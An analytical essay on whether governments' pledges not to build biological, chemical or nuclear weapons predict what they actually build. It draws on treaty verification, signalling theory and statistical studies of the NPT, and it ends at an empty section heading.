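# How well governments' declared technology restraints predict what they build

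## Declared restraints and how to score them as predictions

A declared restraint is a public statement, doctrine or treaty commitment in which a government promises not to build a technology, or to limit what it builds. Governments have made such declarations about poison gas, germ weapons and nuclear weapons for about a century, and more recently about autonomous weapons and advanced AI. Other governments treat them as forecasts. A neighbor deciding whether to stock vaccines or start its own program wants to know what the declaring state will be developing and stockpiling in ten years, and the declaration is often the easiest evidence to get.

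A declared restraint can also be poor evidence of what a government will build. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which bans germ weapons outright, opened for signature on 10 April 1972, and the United States and the Soviet Union both signed it that year. The United States had already ended its program after President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 and ordered the military to destroy its stocks. According to *Russia Biological Overview*, a country profile by the US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Soviet Union was secretly expanding and modernizing its program in the same years that it joined the ban.

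Of the two statements, only the American one was true. Knowing that a state had signed did not help predict what it would build, at least within this pair, because both states had signed. Outsiders could not be sure at the time that the Soviet statement was false. American and British intelligence agencies suspected the Soviet program but could not confirm it until a Soviet scientist defected in 1989.

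### Kinds of declaration and stages of building

Governments restrain themselves in at least four ways, and these commit them to very different things.

In a unilateral renunciation, one government decides on its own to give up a whole class of weapon, as Nixon did. A later government can reverse the decision without anyone else's agreement.

Treaty membership adds a legal duty, sometimes inspectors, and usually a formal way to withdraw. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), for example, lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. A state can therefore sign in good faith but later change its mind and build, in which case its pledge was honest but failed as a prediction.

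Limits on use restrict when a government may use a weapon but still let it own one. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, and many states joined with reservations that turned the ban into a promise not to use them first. The Soviet Union joined on those terms in 1928 and worked on biological weapons throughout the following decades. This work broke no promise because the protocol did not cover development or production, so joining it was not a forecast of what the Soviet Union would build.

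Warnings about risk are the weakest of the four. The preamble to the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), warns of "the devastation that would be visited upon all mankind by a nuclear war". The treaty's three depositary governments, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and the United States, all had nuclear arsenals and kept them. A warning commits its author to nothing, so strictly it is not a declared restraint. Warnings are on the list because audiences so often mistake them for restraints.

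Building a weapon also has stages. Research covers everything from basic science to a tested design. Production capacity is the ability to make the weapon in quantity. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) defines it more exactly as the amount of a specific chemical that a plant could make in a year, judged by test runs or, if there are none, by the plant's design. A stockpile is the finished weapons or agent in storage. Deployment means that armed forces hold the weapons and have the delivery systems, training and orders to use them.

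A statement can be true of one stage of a weapons program and false of another. If a government says it has no biological weapons but keeps an idle plant that could fill bombs within weeks of an order, its claim is accurate about the stockpile but badly misleading about capacity. Russia currently says, in NTI's paraphrase, that it keeps no stockpile and does no "illegal" development or production. Whether that is true depends partly on how the law distinguishes work on weapons from work on defenses against them, and the same laboratory can be used for either.

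Scoring a declaration requires deciding in advance what exactly the government promised, which stage of building the promise covers, and over what period. Otherwise, a critic who counts a vaccine laboratory as a broken promise and a defender who counts only finished bombs can reach opposite verdicts on the same state.

### What the three treaties forbid, permit and check

The BWC forbids its parties to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs and toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" (prophylactic means disease-preventing, as with vaccines). Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Because the treaty bans agents by purpose and does not list organisms, it also covers microbes engineered after 1972. It separately forbids weapons and delivery equipment designed to spread germs and toxins. The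 text does not expressly ban their use, which the Geneva Protocol already covered, but later conferences of the parties agreed that the ban extends to it.

The drawback of that breadth is that it leaves a lot of room for defensive research. A team testing an anthrax vaccine needs live anthrax, and may need to turn it into an aerosol to see whether the vaccine protects against inhaled spores. An offensive program would run many of the same experiments. Quantity helps distinguish the two, since vaccine research does not need tons of agent, but at small scale they differ mostly in what their sponsors intend.

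The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 parties and no verification mechanism, Barry de Vries writes in *Biological Weapons* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war center at the US Military Academy. A party that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia and the United States each have a veto. Suresh writes in *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* that during the negotiations, Moscow feared inspectors would be American spies, and Washington doubted that inspections would catch a hidden Soviet program. The United States rejected a verification protocol in 2001. The convention still relies on parties to file annual forms about their laboratories and defense work, but even in the record years of 2022 and 2023, only a little over half did so.

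The CWC, in force since 1997, uses a similar definition. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, an explanation by India's national authority for the convention, describes the quantity test as a guard against abuse of the intent test. A government can claim any intention, but it has trouble justifying a large stockpile of nerve agent. The permitted purposes in the treaty text published by the OPCW, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, include industry, medicine, protection against chemical attack and riot control by police. A party may also run one small plant that makes the most dangerous listed agents, for uses such as testing masks and antidotes.

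Each party to the Chemical Weapons Convention declares its weapons, its weapons plants and the relevant parts of its chemical industry. OPCW teams then inspect what it has declared, and a party that suspects another of having an undeclared site can request a challenge inspection. The system is weakest when a government leaves something out of its declaration. The OPCW (2026) reported further evidence that Syria's former government had withheld information on the extent of its program, which made its declaration only partly true.

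Under the NPT, in force since 1970, states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 promise not to pass weapons on and to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. They don't promise to stop building weapons, so their membership predicts nothing about their arsenals. Every other member promises not to manufacture or acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty doesn't define "manufacture", so it is unclear how far design work can go before it becomes a breach. The treaty also protects an "inalienable right" to civilian nuclear energy. Governments that enrich uranium for power stations rely on that right, though the same machines, run for longer, can produce material for a bomb.

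Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the promise by measuring declared uranium and plutonium, sealing containers and running cameras at the sites between visits. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 they carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals. States can also accept an additional protocol, which gives the agency more information and access to more places.

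The agency's conclusions are narrower than its workload might suggest. In 2024 the IAEA had comprehensive agreements in force with 182 states:

| What the agency could conclude for 2024 | States |
|---|---|
| All nuclear material in the country stayed in peaceful use | 75 |
| Declared material stayed in peaceful use; additional protocol in force, but the search for undeclared activity was unfinished | 61 |
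| Declared material stayed in peaceful use; no additional protocol | 31 |
| No conclusion, because an old simplified agreement gave inspectors too little to go on | 15 |

For about half of these states, then, the agency could confirm what the government had declared but could not yet rule out that something was missing from the declaration. Most of these states are surely hiding nothing, and many have little or no nuclear industry. But a finding that the declared material is in place does not establish that there is no weapons program, though people often quote it as if it did.

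Scoring a declared restraint depends on inspectors having access. In June 2026 the IAEA's board adopted a resolution recording that inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's previously declared enriched uranium for nearly a year (IAEA, 2026). The agency estimated that Iran had held 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60% before the US and Israeli attacks, Reuters reported (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). Iran had not told the agency how much survived or where it was.

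### The likelihood ratio

Where inspectors cannot settle the matter, outsiders have to decide how much weight to give the declaration itself. The standard tool for this is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(declares | will not build) / P(declares | will build)

The likelihood ratio is the probability that a state declares restraint if it will not build the weapon, divided by the probability that it declares restraint if it will. A ratio of 1 means that builders and non-builders are equally likely to declare restraint, so a declaration is not evidence either way. The further the ratio rises above 1, the more strongly a declaration suggests that the state will not build the weapon.

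In an invented example, 80 of 100 states will not build a certain weapon and 20 will. Of the non-builders, 95% declare restraint, and so do 60% of the builders, who want to avoid sanctions and suspicion. A non-builder is therefore 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.58, times as likely as a builder to declare restraint. Before a state declares restraint, the odds that it will not build are 4 to 1. Multiplying by 1.58 raises them to about 6.3 to 1, a probability of 86%. The counts give the same answer, since 76 non-builders and 12 builders declare restraint, and 76 out of 88 is 86%.

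Pledges should be compared with what an observer would have expected without them. In this record, 86% of pledges held, but an observer would have expected 80% of those states not to build even if they had pledged nothing. The difference is only six percentage points because most of the states were never going to build, so the 86% alone could make pledges look more reliable than they are.

When nearly every state declares restraint, an observer learns far more from a refusal than from a declaration. In this example, only 4 non-builders and 8 builders stay silent, so learning that a state is silent lowers the chance that it will not build from 80% to 33%.

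The ratio depends mostly on what share of builders would make the declaration. For the pledge to raise the 80% belief to 95%, the ratio would have to reach 4.75, so no more than 20% of builders could be making it. If 95% of builders made it, the ratio would be 1 and the belief would stay at 80%. The ratio measures how well declarations distinguish states that build the weapon from states that don't, not whether a pledge changes what a government does. It would be the same whether signing had restrained the signatories or had only attracted states with no interest in the weapon.

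### Two errors and a biased record

An outsider can err by believing a false pledge or by disbelieving a true one. In the invented example, a government that trusts every declaration is wrong about 12 of 88 states, and one that trusts none is wrong about 76. Trust may still be the wrong policy, because one error can do far more harm than the other. With odds of 6.3 to 1 that a declaring state is honest, suspicion is better only if believing a false pledge would do more than about 6.3 times as much harm as disbelieving a true one. Many governments would say it would for a weapon that could destroy a city. But a state that wrongly suspects its neighbor may start a program of its own, and the neighbor may then respond.

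The BWC offers little help with either error. In the Lieber Institute article, De Vries describes Russia's false allegations that Ukrainian laboratories were doing biological weapons research. Russia took the allegations to the Security Council, but no independent fact-finding followed. Whether or not Russian officials believed them, Ukraine had no inspectorate that could clear it.

Undetected cheating distorts estimates of the ratio by making promises look more informative than they are. A government that breaks a pledge hides the evidence, and if it hides it well, historians will count it among the states that kept their word. Suppose that in the example half of the 12 builders that declared restraint are never found out, while the 8 that made no pledge build openly. The record would then show 86 non-builders, 82 of which declared restraint, and 14 builders, 6 of which did. The apparent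 ratio would be about 2.2, when the true one is 1.6.

Other distortions have the opposite effect and inflate the count of broken pledges. Broken pledges lead to scandals, defectors' memoirs and books, while a state that keeps its pledge leaves few documents to show it, so a collection of famous cases will include too many violations. False accusations that historians accept add violations that never happened. The best-documented violators also tend to be governments that lost a war, collapsed or let inspectors in. Even their records can remain partly closed. NTI notes that many details of the Soviet Union's biological defense work, including how far it overlapped with the weapons program, remain undisclosed.

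## Why a promise of restraint may or may not carry information

The likelihood ratio doesn't explain why some pledges distinguish well between governments that will build a technology and those that won't, while others hardly do so at all. Most scholars who study this question start with what a government would lose by making the pledge without meaning it.

The political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). In *Robert Jervis*, a survey of a colleague's work, Snyder describes signals as statements of intent that a government can make "on the cheap". An index is conduct that would take too much sacrifice to fake, or that is too much a part of what the state is. A speech renouncing nerve gas is a signal, while burning the stockpile in front of foreign observers comes close to an index. Jervis also studied how governments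 manipulate indices, since a government that wants to deceive its rivals has a reason to stage the conduct they rely on.

Game theorists distinguish cheap talk from costly signals. Cheap talk is as easy for an insincere government as for a sincere one. A costly signal is an act that an insincere government would not find worth copying. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) divides costly signals into two types. Leaders can sink costs by doing something expensive up front, such as mobilizing troops. They can also tie their hands by arranging to be punished later, typically by their own public, if they break their word.

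Fearon's leaders were mostly trying to show that they would act. Showing that a government will *not* build a weapon is harder, because a secret builder may gain more from others' trust than an honest government does and will happily pay any flat fee to get it. The cost has to fall more heavily on builders. Scrapping a weapons plant meets that test, since the builder loses something it wants. So does a penalty for getting caught. Roughly, a builder will make a false declaration when

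B > c + p × L

where B is what it gains if others believe the declaration, c is what the declaration costs at once, p is the chance that others catch it, and L is what it loses if they do. An honest government pays c but, unless someone accuses it falsely, never pays L. Signing the BWC cost Moscow little at the time, and with no inspectors p was low, so the Soviet Union could sign while it expanded its program.

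What a government loses when it is caught breaking a promise depends on how other governments respond. Fred Iklé, an American strategist, raised this problem in his 1961 article "After Detection—What?" The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that distrusts arms control, complains that Washington is usually reluctant to call out breaches because it wants to protect the negotiating process (NIPP, 2026). Where that is so, better inspections will deter false declarations less than their detection rate suggests.

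Some statements carry information even without a penalty of this kind. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* models threats that can damage the whole relationship between states, not just their dealings on the issue in dispute. A government that cares little about the issue then has a reason not to bluff, so its threats are informative. This mechanism helps less with pledges of restraint, because refusing to promise is what alarms other states. A government that plans to build therefore has a strong reason to promise restraint anyway.

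### What inspections do to the ratio

In the same example of 100 invented states, 20 will build the weapon. Suppose a treaty now brings inspectors, p rises, and the share of builders that risk a declaration falls from 60% to 10%, while the non-builders behave as before.

| | Without inspections | With inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Builders that declare restraint | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.58 | 9.5 |
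| Chance that a declaring state will not build | 86% | 97% |
| Chance that a silent state will not build | 33% | 18% |

The same pledge now raises an observer's confidence from 80% to 97%, compared with 86% before. Distrusting it is the better policy only if believing a false pledge does more than 38 times as much harm as disbelieving a true one, up from 6.3 times. Silence is also stronger evidence that a state is building, because most builders are now among the silent states.

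### Changing states or sorting them

A pledge can predict conduct very well without constraining anybody. The table assumes that the ten builders that stopped making false declarations stayed outside the treaty and built anyway. But the prospect of inspections might instead have persuaded them to sign and give up the weapon. Then 88 states would declare restraint, 86 of them honestly, and an observer could be 98% sure that any one of them was honest. That is almost the same confidence as before, even though only 10 states would build the weapon instead of 20.

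Political scientists have argued for decades about whether promises restrain states or states mostly promise what they would have done anyway. In the early 1990s the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes and other scholars found that states mostly keep their treaties, even with little enforcement. They blamed most breaches on vague texts, weak administration and social or economic change. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the finding but thought it proved much less than it seemed to, because the treaties may require little change from states. They compared this to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but makes no more mistakes than before, perhaps because it has switched to easier music.

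Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's difficulty by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. Deep treaties need more enforcement, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. Two periods of retaliation are enough to enforce a cut of 5%, but even permanent retaliation cannot enforce a cut of much more than 37%.

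Many Cold War arms agreements were shallow, because the American and Soviet governments could keep them while carrying out much of what they had already planned. The 1972 SALT interim agreement froze the number of land-based missile launchers on each side at roughly existing levels. SALT II, signed in 1979, left room for the number of warheads to grow by 50–70%.

The INF treaty of 1987, which banned a whole class of missiles, and the START cuts that followed went much deeper. Downs and colleagues hesitate to count them as counterexamples, because the Soviet system was collapsing and might have made deep cuts without a treaty. They may be right, but their argument has a weakness. A treaty's depth depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe, so a skeptic can always call a successful treaty shallower than it looks.

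Maurer (2018) points out in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that states also use arms control to gain an advantage, so a willingness to negotiate does not show that a government wants less competition. In the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, for example, Britain and the United States held Japan to six tons of warship for every ten of their own.

The most careful statistical debate on the subject concerned currency rules. Governments that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement promise not to restrict payments for trade and other current transactions. The topic is far from germ warfare, but it has many signatories, many non-signatories and a yearly record of who complied, a combination that is rare in arms control.

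Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, analyzed up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 26% of yearly observations and non-signatories in 76%. A signature was about 3.4 times as common in years without restrictions as in years with them. But much of the decline in restrictions came before governments signed. Starting about four years before signature, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%, in part because the IMF urged governments to remove restrictions before signing. Von Stein argued that comparing signatories with non-signatories is like running a drug trial in which people choose whether to take the drug. After a correction for motives that the data could not capture, such as a government's commitment to open markets, the promise itself seemed to constrain governments little.

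Beth Simmons's earlier work had estimated that the promise cut the probability of restrictions by up to 27 percentage points. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied that von Stein's own estimate still implied a 13-point reduction. They also showed that von Stein had changed several parts of the model at once. With the other parts held fixed, correcting for selection lowered the estimate only from about 16 points to 13 in the second year after a country's last restriction. When they compared signatories with otherwise similar non-signatories, they found effects close to the original 27 points.

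Their deeper objection was that a treaty can sort states and constrain them at the same time. If governments suffer for breaking a promise, those that expect to break it won't sign, and those that sign will try harder to comply when they are later tempted not to. Reform before signature may even be an effect of the treaty, as governments prepare to keep a promise they know will bind them. This is a good reply to the idea that evidence of sorting rules out constraint, but it doesn't settle how large the constraint is, because matching countries on recorded traits cannot account for the unrecorded motives that worried von Stein. Researchers who study the NPT face the same problem.

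While conditions stay the same, the dispute over whether pledges constrain states or only identify those already inclined to restraint makes little difference for predicting whether a signatory will build. It matters when a new leader or enemy appears, because a pledge that constrains may hold for some time after the government begins to regret it, while one that doesn't is reliable only as long as the reasons behind it last.

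### Why honest governments refuse inspectors

Inspections make pledges much more informative, but even governments with nothing to hide often don't welcome them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains that inspectors who can see that a base holds no banned weapons can also see how to attack it. A workable deal has to reveal enough about a state to expose cheating, but not so much that a rival would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

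In their model, one state might arm and another monitors it. If the discounting of future payoffs is left out, the first state will keep the deal as long as

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches work that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, and all of it can be used to reward compliance. G is how much better off the cheater is with the weapon than under the punishment it would otherwise suffer, and k is the cost of the secret work.

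Suppose, with invented numbers, that S is 10, G is 50, k is 1 and λ is 0.1. Monitoring must then have at least a one-in-three chance of catching the work in each period. If the state has better engineers and λ doubles to 0.2, the required chance rises to nearly nine in ten. Pledges by technically advanced states therefore need the most intrusive checks.

Coe and Vaynman prove that if openness did no military harm, some level of monitoring would always make a deal possible, however great the temptation to cheat. In their account, the danger of letting monitors in blocks deals. In their starkest case, Iraq, Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and at the offices of the security service that both hid weapons work and guarded Saddam. The United States was then trying to overthrow him, and the CIA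 had penetrated inspection teams. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, underestimating how often a state that was not building weapons would refuse inspectors.

Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown how few weapons it had, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to protect it. The powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies and newspapers could watch under construction for years. But Downs and colleagues cite histories reporting that Japan systematically broke the naval rules and that the United States missed most of the violations. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20%. Foreign observers could count ships more easily than they could estimate their weight. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that small excesses went unseen, but say governments thought them too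 minor to matter.

Negotiators can sometimes redesign inspections to protect secrets. In the INF talks, the United States first proposed access to missile sites anywhere and at any time, then realized that it could not accept this for its own factories. The final treaty relied on narrower checks. At one Soviet plant, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles.

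These cases show that officials worried about spying, though officials who disliked a treaty for other reasons also had an incentive to cite spying. The theory also leaves out many relevant states, because Coe and Vaynman assume that the first state would arm if there were no deal, and so exclude states that never wanted the weapon. Their model explains why serious rivals seldom sign verified limits, but an observer can't use it to work out how many signatories of a ban were rivals to begin with.

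### Technologies that hide a breach

How much inspectors need to see, and how much they learn by accident, depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) sort military technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, judging by the technology's appearance, production, deployment and the time needed to convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need closer access when the two uses are hard to tell apart, and that access exposes many other secrets when the technology is widely used.

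Their data cover 24 technologies. Some changed category over time, which makes 29 cases:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Governments reached agreements with few technical obstacles. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. Agreements relied on national intelligence or limited inspections. |
| Hard to distinguish | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Some agreements used intrusive inspections. | 5 cases, including cyber weapons, drones and biotechnology since 1953. Governments agreed on almost nothing that they could verify. |

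Missiles show how a technology can move between these categories. In 1964 American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a missile freeze, but in 1972 the two countries agreed to limit missile launchers without inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe emphasize changes in the rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for space flights and weapons. By 1971 its missiles sat in hardened silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites, so American analysts could easily tell the two apart.

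By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock with one to wreck it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the American Space Shuttle to be listed as a banned weapon.

Civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart in both nuclear and biological technology. But nuclear facilities are expensive, few and usually isolated, so inspectors who visit them learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that IAEA inspectors would steal industrial secrets for Moscow, but they also saw a benefit in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb. Biotechnology, by contrast, is used throughout medicine, farming and industry. Vaynman and Volpe describe technologies that are both this widespread and this hard to distinguish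 as a dead zone for arms control.

The Biological Weapons Convention is an awkward case for Vaynman and Volpe, since governments did sign a ban on a technology in the dead zone. They count it as support for their theory because its parties could not verify it. This is reasonable if the question is whether governments can build a working inspection system, but it makes the theory harder to refute. For anyone interpreting declarations, the more useful implication is that governments will tend to give up little by joining bans on such technologies. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the same zone and suggest limiting how states behave with it instead of what they may possess. The drawback, as they admit, is that others can respond only after the harm is done.

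### The case that intentions are unknowable

Some realists doubt that a great power's promise of restraint carries much information. John Mearsheimer has long argued that governments can never be certain of one another's intentions, and that they compete for power partly for that reason. Sebastian Rosato makes the fullest historical case in *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021), which re-examines relationships that historians describe as trusting, among them Britain and the United States around 1900 and the superpowers at the end of the Cold War. He finds that in each case both governments remained acutely uncertain of the other's intentions and competed for security. NIPP's paper adds that hostile states will not limit weapons they consider critical to their goals.

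In *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015), Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd and two other scholars replied to an earlier article by Rosato. Glaser and Kydd had both already argued at length that states can learn about each other's motives from costly acts. Glaser's work stresses choices between offensive and defensive arms, and Kydd's stresses how states gradually build trust.

Rosato argues persuasively that governments seldom reach certainty, but a pledge can be useful without producing it. In the invented example, inspections cut the share of false pledges from 14% to 3%. A government could sensibly buy fewer weapons as a result, though whether 3% is low enough depends on the weapon.

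Change over time is a more serious problem for forecasters. If the 97% describes only what governments intend on the day they sign, and 2% of the sincere ones change their minds each year, only about 80% of signatories will still be keeping their word after ten years. Inspectors could not have detected these changes on the day of signing. They can give warning later if the weapon takes years to build, as a battleship did, but much less if a civilian laboratory can switch to weapons work in months.

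Vaynman argues in a later book that leadership changes and unrest can make adversaries more willing to agree to limits, according to New Books Network's summary, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

### Four predictions

Between them, these theories yield four predictions that the record of past pledges can test.

1. A pledge will be more informative if making it costs a builder something that it wants, such as a stockpile or a production plant. If states that scrapped plants went on to build as often as states that only signed, this prediction is wrong.
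2. Pledges will be more informative when outsiders can see a breach and are willing to punish it. Inspected treaties should then have fewer secret builders among their members, even allowing for the ones that nobody has caught.
3. The easier it is to separate military from civilian work, the more a pledge should reveal. Declarations about biology should be worth less than declarations about large missiles.
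4. Pledges will hold more often when the government sees little military use in the weapon. If everyone already knew that, the pledge adds little to a forecast, however faithfully the government keeps it. It tells outsiders most when they could not otherwise have known that the government had lost interest.

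## How often states that gave up weapons went on to seek them

Testing whether pledges predict what states build requires a list of states that promised not to build a weapon and a list of states that tried to build one. The first is easy to compile because treaty membership is public. The second depends on judgments about secret programs, and scholars who have read the same histories disagree about which states belong on it.

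### Who counts as seeking a bomb

Political scientists usually sort states by how far they got toward a nuclear weapon. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, built an influential dataset with three stages. A state is exploring when its leaders authorize a look at the option or put nuclear research under a defense agency. It is pursuing a weapon when it goes further, such as by making a cabinet-level decision to go ahead or working on equipment that is only useful in a bomb. It has acquired a weapon when it tests a device or assembles one that works. Analysts at PNNL, a US government laboratory, later treated these categories as correct when they tested a forecasting model, so any coding mistakes would also have affected the model's score.

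Jo and Gartzke (2006) do not code an exploring stage in *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*. They count a program from the year a country's top leader authorizes it to the year a leader ends it, so they exclude the unauthorized work on explosives that Indian scientists continued from 1967 to 1971. For states that never admitted a program, they use the year nuclear activity noticeably increased, and they count buying power reactors as activity.

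That rule can make lawful behavior look like a broken promise. Jo and Gartzke date Iraq's program to 1973, when Iraq began negotiating to buy French reactors. They date Iran's to 1974, when the Shah's government set up an atomic energy organization and signed a ten-year fuel contract with the United States. The NPT allows all of this. Both countries did secret work later, so they probably belong on the list, but their first years on it are doubtful.

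In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017), Bleek counts 31 states that at least explored a program and ten that acquired deliverable weapons. Summaries of the paper differ on how many states launched programs. The number is 17 in the summary published by Harvard's Belfer Center and 16 in the Middlebury Institute's.

Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024), which adapts Bleek's data, counts a state as pursuing nuclear weapons even if its program aims only at being able to build one on short notice. It counts a state as possessing them only if the state has a nuclear explosive it can deliver, so a test alone, like India's in 1974, isn't enough. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine don't count as possessors because they never had operational control of the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

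The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, lists 22 states that abandoned nuclear weapons or programs, twice as many as Jo and Gartzke. But its later group includes states that merely had nuclear weapons on their territory, whether or not they sought their own. This brings in Belarus and probably Canada, where the United States kept warheads until 1984.

The number of NPT members that broke their pledge depends on the list used. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, names five members that tried to cheat: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria. Jo and Gartzke list 13 states, besides the five recognized nuclear powers, with an active nuclear weapons program after 1970. By their dates and the treaty's membership record, six of these were members while their programs ran: Iran,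 Iraq, North Korea, Romania, Taiwan and Yugoslavia. South Korea would be a seventh, but Jo and Gartzke end its program in 1975, the year it ratified the treaty.

Only three states are on both lists. Jo and Gartzke leave out Libya, though they note that the scholar Ariel Levite counted Libya and Algeria as "still trying" in 2002. Syria's reactor became known only in 2007. The combined list, including South Korea, has ten violators.

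Between 3% and 5% of the NPT's roughly 190 members broke their promise not to seek nuclear weapons. This low rate doesn't show how much the promise restrained members.

### Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tabulated 13 statistical studies of the NPT and nuclear proliferation in their 2016 article *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* Six of the studies found that members were less likely to seek or get nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*.

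This split is weaker evidence against the treaty than it looks. The 13 studies are not independent, since they draw on much the same few dozen national histories with different codings and control variables. With so few cases, a study can easily miss a real effect. The CSIS essay also cites work by Alexander Montgomery and Scott Sagan showing that recoding a handful of events can weaken a finding or change it altogether.

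Fuhrmann and Lupu then made their own estimate for 1970 to 2000, counting each country in each year as a separate observation. To compare members with non-members that had been about as likely to join, they needed a measure of each government's attitude toward treaties before it signed this one.

Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated each government's position from its decisions to ratify or ignore other global treaties, much as political scientists estimate a senator's position from a long series of votes. They used these positions to estimate each state's probability of ratifying the NPT. They then paired country-years that were very similar on this probability and the model's other variables, but where one state had joined the treaty and the other had not, and ran a regression on the matched sample.

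The estimated chance that a state pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for otherwise similar members.

On these figures, if the matched sample held equal numbers of member and non-member years, members would account for 51% of the years without pursuit and 15% of the years with it, a rough likelihood ratio of about 3.5. This ratio measures the evidence that membership adds for an observer who already knows everything else in the model, such as how readily the state joined treaties in general. It is close to the 3.4 that von Stein's raw figures gave for promises about currency rules.

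Yearly data make the evidence look more plentiful than it is, however. By Jo and Gartzke's dates, states outside the NPT ran weapons programs in 145 country-years between 1970 and 2000, excluding France and China, which the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers. Those country-years come from only eight countries, and India, Israel and Pakistan account for 89 of them. Statisticians can widen their margins of error to allow for this, but the number of cases is still small.

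### Whether anyone can measure the treaty's effect

The second CSIS essay says the NPT's effect may be a "fundamentally unidentified question". The economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke use this term for a question that no amount of the available data could settle, because the supposed cause is too entangled with everything else. As with the currency rules, governments chose whether to join the treaty. To measure its effect properly, researchers would need to rerun history without it or find states that joined by lottery.

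The essay describes three hypothetical groups of governments. Governments in the first never wanted the weapon and joined gladly, because membership gave them access to civilian nuclear technology. Those in the second meant to build it but joined under pressure from allies, then found that inspections made building too risky. In the third, a new leader wanted the bomb and regretted a predecessor's signature, but expected that expelling the inspectors would alarm powerful states. The treaty restrained only the second and third groups. All three look the same in the data, and the second and third have good reason to present themselves as the first.

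Near-universal membership in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty makes it even harder to judge the treaty's effect. Knox and Squassoni (2021) count 57 members at the end of 1970 and 191 at the time of writing. By 2000 only Cuba, India, Israel and Pakistan were still outside. Any comparison for the later years has to use those four to estimate what states would do without the treaty, and three of them had nuclear weapons.

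Fuhrmann and Lupu's reply rests on the matching and on tests showing that an unmeasured factor would have to be quite strong to overturn the result. The CSIS essay calls their study the most credible statistical answer so far and accepts it as strong evidence if hidden factors are limited. But it notes that these factors may not be limited, because a government that wants a bomb will hide the signs.

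Secret weapons ambitions could bias the estimate of the treaty's effect in either direction. If governments that secretly wanted weapons stayed out, the estimate is too high, because it includes restraint that members would have shown anyway. But some governments that wanted weapons joined for cover, which makes the estimate too low. Iraq ratified in 1969 and Iran in 1970, well before most of the world. A government's general tendency to join treaties is a poor guide to cases like these.

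A different kind of evidence suggests that the NPT has some effect. According to the first CSIS essay, inspections produced information that other governments acted on, for example by sanctioning Iran, and no state has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its safeguards. North Korea came closest, but it withdrew three years before its first test in 2006. Skeptics correctly answer that the treaty has no enforcement of its own, but it does give other governments grounds to act. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria without any treaty authority, so some of the deterrence may come from a few states' willingness to use force.

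Even without settling any of this, a forecaster can learn something from how well the membership list predicted which states would seek a bomb.

### A likelihood ratio from the nuclear record

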